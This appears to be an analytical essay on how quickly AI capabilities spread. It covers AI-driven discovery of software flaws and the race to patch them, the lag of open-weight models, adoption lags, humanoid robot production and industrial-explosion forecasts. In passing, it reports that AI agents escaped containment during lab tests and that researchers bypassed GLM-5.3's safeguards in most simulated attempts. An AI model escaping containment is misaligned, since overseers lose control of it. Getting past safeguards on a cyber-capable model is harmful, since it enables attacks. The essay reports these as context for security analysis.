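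Attackers also have to complete a chain of steps, and defenders can break it at any point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. An attacker with a 95% chance of success at each step would capture the network 19% of the time (0.95³²) if one failure ended the attack. Real attackers can usually try again, so this understates their chances. But a hospital with one unpatched system can still limit the damage by separating its networks and watching for intruders.

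Attackers also need time to profit from a break-in. SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns* describes a flaw that attackers began to exploit five days after its fix came out. Criminals began using it about six weeks later for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Defenders had those weeks to look for the intruders, though the first intruders may have been spies who never wanted a ransom.

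### Could weak links make harm come sooner?

Jones argues that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks. AI has to improve almost every essential task to raise output a great deal, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. He gives the examples of a malicious person using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the two-task formula used earlier for economic growth, making one task unlimited doubles output, while cutting it to a tenth of its former level reduces output by 82%.

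The formula overstates the harm from a short outage because it leaves out stocks, manual substitutes and repairs. Supermarkets can move food to other refrigerators, and banks keep backups. Jones shows that a successful attack could be very costly, but the likelihood of one depends on how well defenders prepare and what attackers want, and many criminals prefer a victim who can pay.

The main reply is that defenders can search their own code first. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Companies using another Anthropic model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was faster than open-source repair largely because the companies were working on their own code. Epoch AI points out that many defenders can search at once. When a company removes a flaw before releasing a program, attackers can't exploit it and the program doesn't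 need an emergency update to fix it.

This reply is strongest for companies that write their own software and control its updates, such as browser makers and cloud providers, and much weaker for old software. IPinfo also tracked 265,141 sites running older, mostly unsupported versions of PHP and found that only 2.8% moved to a fixed version within two weeks. A hospital that depends on a machine whose manufacturer has closed may not be able to get a fix at all, even if AI finds the flaw.

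### A head start of six or seven months

Anthropic could limit access to its own model, but not to similar models from other companies. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, estimates how long such a restriction can help. The best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

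Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and delayed its public release by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic still got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They regard GLM-5.3 as one of the models that Project Glasswing was meant to prepare for. On Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 was not yet as capable as Mythos Preview, because a lag of six or seven months puts it level with the leading models of January or February. Adding the same lag to Mythos Preview's date of 7 April gives October or early November 2026 for an equally capable open-weight model.

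If a company confirms a flaw on the first day, writes a fix in two weeks and its customers install it at the median pace, half of them are protected after 101 days, well within the head start of six or seven months. If writing the fix takes 103 days, as it did for ServiceNow's customers, the total is 190 days, and attackers catch up while about half the systems are still vulnerable. Confirmation is rarely immediate either. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had reported only 13% of the possible flaws it had found in open-source software to the people who could fix them. The head start is probably long enough for a well-run software company, but not for most of the organisations that use its products.

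### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts of capability were mostly too low. Mythos Preview arrived about nine months earlier than the AI with comparable hacking ability in *AI 2027*. It was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks, less than a year after the NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. In 2026, AI agents escaped containment during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The NCSC's 2024 forecast was more accurate because the two years it covered ended in January 2026, before the breakthrough it had assumed would not happen.

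The NCSC was too cautious about what AI could do but has so far been right that skilled people would stay involved in advanced attacks. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and that people still chose the targets. The 8% is best read as a minimum, because an attacker's use of AI may leave no trace. Moody's knew of no publicly documented campaign by real attackers on the scale of the laboratory incidents.

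In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, predicted a surge in fixes and a disproportionate gain for attackers. The surge came, but the predicted gain for attackers looks too high for now. One likely reason is that attackers already had many old flaws to exploit, so finding new ones faster helped them little. Among Detectify's customers, between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open, depending on the region, had been exposed for more than 90 days.

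The NCSC's prediction that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks is nearly untestable, because nobody can observe the same two years without AI. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began with exploited flaws, more than twice the share that began with stolen passwords and other credentials. That is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show that AI was the cause. The forecast that attackers would need even less than "days" is also hard to assess, because Rapid7's average of three days is still a matter of days and the NCSC gave no starting figure to compare it with.

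In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that successful attacks would increase greatly if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available and defenders did not install fixes much faster. GLM-5.3 became available for download only around the end of August, so Rapid7's figures for the third quarter cover about one month of its use.

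## Why physical and digital deployment are hard to compare

Hosting companies could update 96% of their websites in two days, but replacing 96% of a country's forklifts would take longer, even if the new forklifts were much better. Forecasters often use delays in deploying physical technology to predict delays for digital technology, or the reverse. For example, they use the spread of electric motors to predict the spread of chatbots, or the spread of chatbots to predict the spread of robots. Whether this works depends on which causes of delay the two technologies share.

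### Seven differences that change an adoption lag

| Property | Online software, such as a chatbot | A machine, such as a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing, if a computer has room to run it | Thousands of dollars in parts and labour |
| Time to update | Hours to weeks | Months or years if the hardware has to change |
| Cost and reversibility of failure | Usually small and easy to undo | May injure someone or break equipment |
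| Fit to each site | Much the same everywhere until it connects to a firm's own systems | Floors, layouts, power supply and tools all differ |
| Life of existing equipment | Runs on devices people already own | Often competes with machines that still work |
| Permission needed | An account, or an employer's approval | Safety standards, insurers and local authorities |
| Speed of learning from use | Millions of recorded uses a day | Depends on how many machines are working |

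A chatbot supplier with enough computers can serve ten million new users tomorrow, but if the same number of people want a robot, most of them have to wait, and the lag depends on how fast production can grow. Robots are also slower to update because some faults, such as a worn-out wrist joint, require new parts rather than a software download. This adds to the lag because cautious buyers wait until the faults are fixed.

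Existing equipment can delay a technology even if everyone wants it. If a machine lasts 20 years and owners replace it only when it wears out, about 5% of owners buy a new one each year, so a better machine takes ten years to reach half of them. People can start using a chatbot without waiting for anything to wear out. Differences between sites can also slow physical deployment, because an installer who has to measure, adapt and test at every factory may need almost as long for the hundredth customer as for the tenth.

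The harm a system could do if it fails affects how hard it is to get permission to deploy it. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a factory has to know beforehand that a robot won't crush anyone. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that pressing the button on a robot that balances on two legs could make it fall on people nearby. Somebody has to invent a safe way to stop such a robot before a safety standard can require it.

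Developers learn from use more slowly with robots than with chatbots because there are fewer robots. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million attempts. A thousand robots that each attempt 100 tasks a day would encounter it about once every ten days, while a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would encounter it about 100 times a day.

Few products fit entirely into the physical or the digital category. Hospitals have to retest radiology software on their own scans, so it needs work at each site, as a machine does. Ukraine's cheapest drones are machines, but soldiers can stop using a model that fails, so a failure does little harm.

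### Two centuries of adoption lags

The longest record of adoption lags comes from economic history. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including newer ones from computing and sustainable energy, in 139 countries and reports an average lag of 41 years.

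Both averages measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, averaged over many countries that were poor or far from the inventor. Neither is therefore a good forecast of how long AI will take in the United States. Chatbots reached most countries almost at once, so their lag by this measure is close to zero.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends Comin and Hobijn's model to measure both when a technology arrives in a country and how much people use it afterward. In the model, use follows a curve of roughly the same shape in every country. A late arrival shifts the curve to the right, and barriers to using the technology lower it. If the leading country ends up with 80 tractors per 1,000 farm workers, a country that follows a curve of the same shape 20 years later but reaches only 40 has a lag of 20 years and half the intensity. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*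 finds that developing economies use new technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For AI, most of the uncertainty is about the height of the curve, which the 45-year average lag doesn't measure.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, even though copies cost nothing, because some firms wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change how they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He expects hardware to take longer, and a technology to need more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

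Linux is a rather extreme example, since it had to displace operating systems that already worked, and the year its main rival gave in is a late endpoint to choose. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking that this time is different. But in Comin and Hobijn's data, newer technologies have spread faster than older ones, which supports the reader.

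### Trying a chatbot is not like installing a machine

The best regular figures on generative AI use in the United States come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run every quarter. According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 39.4% of respondents had used it by August 2024. Among people with jobs, 28% used it at work but only 10.9% did so every day. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) put overall use at 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64, 10 percentage points more than a year before.

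Newer figures from the same survey, in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), show that this use is thinly spread. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The difference is proportionally larger for individual job tasks. More than 40% of tasks have at least a fifth of the people who do them using AI for them, but fewer than 3% have at least half.

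A person can become a chatbot user by typing one question, for free and without commitment. Installing a machine means buying it, clearing space for it and often removing what was there before. Installation counts therefore reflect decisions to change how work is done, while chatbot user counts also include people who were only curious. Installation counts can still overstate use, because they include idle machines.

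Historians measured the spread of electric motors as a share of factory power. The closest equivalent for generative AI is its share of work hours, for which Karger and colleagues used a starting figure of 3.35% in 2024. The share of people who had tried generative AI by August of that year was almost 12 times as high.

The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* says that generative AI is spreading as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s. But a computer then cost thousands of dollars and many chatbots are free, so the similar pace is less impressive than it sounds. Rankings can also reverse depending on who is surveyed. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that worker surveys find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while firm surveys find the opposite.

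### Novices in a biology laboratory

Chatbots can reach people quickly and still do little to help with hands-on work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025 in laboratory biology, where experts worry that AI could teach dangerous skills to untrained people. The models already outperformed experts on written biology tests.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was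 how many people completed a core set of three tasks.

Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, running from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

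AI helped novices much more with tasks on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. The lowest plausible effect on the computer is about the same as the highest plausible effect in the laboratory. Although the ratios are only roughly comparable, because this study measured accuracy and the laboratory study measured completed tasks, the gap is too large to ignore.

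One explanation for the gap is that written advice conveys manual skill badly. Another is that novices don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' results support the second, because the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. If the second explanation is right, part of the gap comes from inexperience with AI and has little to do with laboratories.

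Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would succeed. Both figures were much too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, lies within the trial's range of uncertainty. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated how hard the work was than that they misjudged how much AI would help. It also can't set an upper limit on the danger in late 2026, because the models are more than a year newer than those tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

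### Humanoid robots and their production targets

A capable humanoid robot would avoid some of the work of fitting machines to sites, because it could use doors, stairs and tools made for people. Companies have set ambitious targets for producing these robots.

| Target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agility Robotics: 10,000 a year from its factory | About 150 to 500 a year, by an April estimate |
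| Tesla, late 2025: a million a year within five years | Production on the factory line had begun by October, with no output figure |
| Tesla, October 2026: 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Deliveries to customers planned for late 2027 |
| A humanoid company's chief executive: robots in 10% of US households by 2030 | World production of all humanoids was about 16,000 in 2025 |

ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Tesla has started building its Optimus robot in a former car production area in California, and that Elon Musk warned that output would grow slowly. According to UDN's *特斯拉Optimus人形機器人 拚明年底出貨*, he said reaching 20,000 robots a week might take a year or slightly longer. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and AI as the unsolved problems. A month earlier, in *Elon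 Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week*, Tiarsmith (2026) had also blamed the hands for upsetting the schedule. Much of the delay is therefore due to missing capability, as it was with Musk's robotaxis.

Mass-producing humanoid robots would be hard even if their hands worked perfectly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the figure of 16,000 humanoids made worldwide in one year. Tesla's target is just over a million a year, so it would have to make more than that every week. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are precision gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If reducer makers sold to nobody else, they could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, about half of Tesla's target. Robots with hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus could need three times as many reducers.

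Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production was doubling every six months, but they distrust the trend because it starts from almost nothing and customers buy most of the robots for research or marketing. Even if it continued, the world would have made only about 5.5 million humanoids by the end of 2029. The total would pass 13 million, equivalent to about ten per cent of American households, during 2030. The chief executive's claim therefore requires an abnormal growth rate to last for five years and most of the robots to go to American homes.

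Brooks, who quotes the claim, says no technology has ever come close to spreading that fast. Generative AI did spread that fast, since well over 10% of Americans had used it within two years of ChatGPT's launch, but they didn't have to put a new machine in the house.

He has reviewed his own forecasts every January since 2018 and plans to continue until 2050. In the 2026 scorecard, he judges that they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But he is grading his own forecasts, and he has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but depend on hidden human help. That category could keep him from counting his robotaxi forecast as wrong.

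His new prediction is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has long experience here, since his former company delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018. He points out that a person remotely controls the robots in companies' live demonstrations of object handling, and that the batteries last minutes rather than hours. But "pathetic" is too vague to score. A forecast that no robot on sale could button a shirt in under a minute, for instance, would be much easier to check.

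Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, disagrees about the hands. He argues that robots mostly lack a mind to control them, and that better AI would let crude hands do useful work. He notes that people with simple hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s. Denain and Rivière partly agree, since warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. Tesla's trouble counts against Binder's view only for jobs that need dexterous fingers, so the first useful robots may not look much like Optimus.

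Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked only eight hours a day at half a person's speed, it would take about eight months. Most factories would accept either payback time, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle once a robot can do the job reliably.

### A million robots a month

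Some forecasters expect AI to remove these limits on production very quickly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligent AI starts running special economic zones in 2028. Governments waive red tape there, and companies convert existing factories to make robots. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Taken on its own, the zones' economy would double in about a year, whereas the present world economy takes about 20 years.

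Forethought, a research organisation, calls this kind of growth an industrial explosion. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

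*AI 2027* supports its one-year doubling time with a calculation about Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 590,000 tons and produces that weight in cars in about five months. The scenario argues for much faster growth on the grounds that insects and plants can double in weeks.

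However, a car factory doesn't make its own steel, chips, batteries or electricity, and making a ton of cars is different from making a ton of machine tools. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues more generally, in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, that expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of everything that goes into it. Insects show that fast copying is physically possible, but not how long it would take to design a machine that does it. According to Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, almost nobody is trying to estimate how long AI would need to develop particular technologies like this.

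Binder's estimate is the best answer to the objection about parts. He uses official US tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and the equipment each one holds. He calculates from them the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its output. Production would double in about a year, or well under two years once he allows for construction time. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months.

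This is how fast an economy could grow once it is fully automated. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double at first because power stations need so much equipment, and robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. His calculation assumes AI that can already do any human job, so it is not evidence about when such AI will exist.

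*AI 2027* uses the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War as its model and assumes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster. This comparison can be checked against production records. Denain and Rivière collected growth rates before and after sudden jumps in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
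| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

If humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière assume in one example, a million a month a year later would be a 60-fold increase. No growth rate in the table is close to that. Five years of growth would be a 172-fold increase at the fighter planes' rate (2.8⁵) and a 25-fold increase at the Soviet tanks' rate, so a 60-fold increase in one year is roughly what "five times faster than the war" implies. The scenario is consistent with its own assumption, but the result depends almost entirely on the factor of five, which the scenario describes as a reasonable guess and very uncertain.

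If demand jumps at the end of 2027 and humans manage the production, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The world already makes about 49 million drones and wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners and other simple machines, so a million robots a month would be remarkable only if they were much more capable than these.

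That leaves the shortage of skilled workers. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to guide people through every detail of building a factory. In the Active Site trial, the closest test of this idea, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. The trial is a weak test of a superintelligent instructor, but it gives some reason to doubt that expert advice quickly turns beginners into experts. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This assumes that they could learn it. If the remaining task were connecting factories to the high-voltage grid, most displaced office workers couldn't help much for the first few years.

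Binder answers the objection that AI will spread slowly by arguing that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a forecast covering the whole century, but a few years matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to build a factory or train as an electrician.

### Chips, power and data centres

Digital services also depend on logistics, though users rarely notice. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it requires chips, electricity and a building to house them. Brooks notes that the largest models take up more than a terabyte of memory, too much for a phone or a cheap robot, so their users depend on a data centre.

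A rough calculation shows when AI's electricity use starts to matter. *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* suggests imagining an AI that can replace a remote worker and runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (an assumed figure), a 400-megawatt data centre could run about 286,000 such workers. Tesla plans to have that much computing power for training its own AI by the end of 2026. One AI worker for each of the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force would need about 240 gigawatts, around half the country's average electricity use. On Binder's figures, the electricity sector takes about four years to double in an all-out expansion, so adding that much would take more than two years.

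The calculation exaggerates the problem if one chip can do the work of several people, which is likely for simple tasks. Better algorithms also reduce the need for construction, whereas a car factory has no comparable way to make twice as many cars from the same steel. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 to better algorithms.

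AI can spread as fast as other software while there are spare chips and power. After that, a supplier can serve more people only as fast as it builds data centres or reduces the computing needed for each task. Power is already a practical concern. Tesla told shareholders in October that limits on the grid and on available power were driving demand for its large batteries from data centres, though it has an interest in saying so. Tesla is also building its own chip factory in Texas and expects to start up the equipment in 2027.

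### When one domain is a fair guide to the other

A past technology is most useful as a guide to a new one when the same step delays both. Electric motors are a reasonable guide to new software in hospital equipment, because in both cases owners have old machines that still work and are hard to stop using. They are a poor guide to chatbots on phones, which people can start using without waiting for old equipment to wear out.

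Software is most useful as a precedent for physical deployment when the machines are already in place and the new capability arrives as a download. Tesla's driver-assistance software reaches cars that people already own, so it doesn't have to wait for new cars to be built or old ones replaced. It still needs regulatory approval, and by October 2026 it was available in nine European Union countries, four of which had approved it since the second quarter. Another app is a good precedent for the download, but earlier rules on cars are a better one for the approvals.

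Forecasting the deployment of most physical products requires a separate precedent for each step. For a warehouse robot, forecasters can use the history of AI models to estimate how fast its control software will improve, factory construction to estimate how fast production can grow, and earlier warehouse machinery to estimate how long each installation will take. The durations of steps that run at the same time shouldn't be added together, and if one step takes much longer than the others, its precedent matters most. The comparison also has to use the same measure on both sides, such as the share of work done, and failures should be about equally serious. For example, a chatbot's record of millions of harmless mistakes is of little use in predicting how soon anyone will trust a robot to lift a patient.

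How quickly a technology is deployed can depend more on who makes the decisions than on whether it is physical. Brooks did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would expand its use of the Falcon 9 rocket. Falcon 9 had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of about 38% a year. A rocket is physical, but SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches and did not have to persuade thousands of separate buyers. Falcon 9 may be a better precedent than any household appliance for robots that a company builds for its own warehouses.
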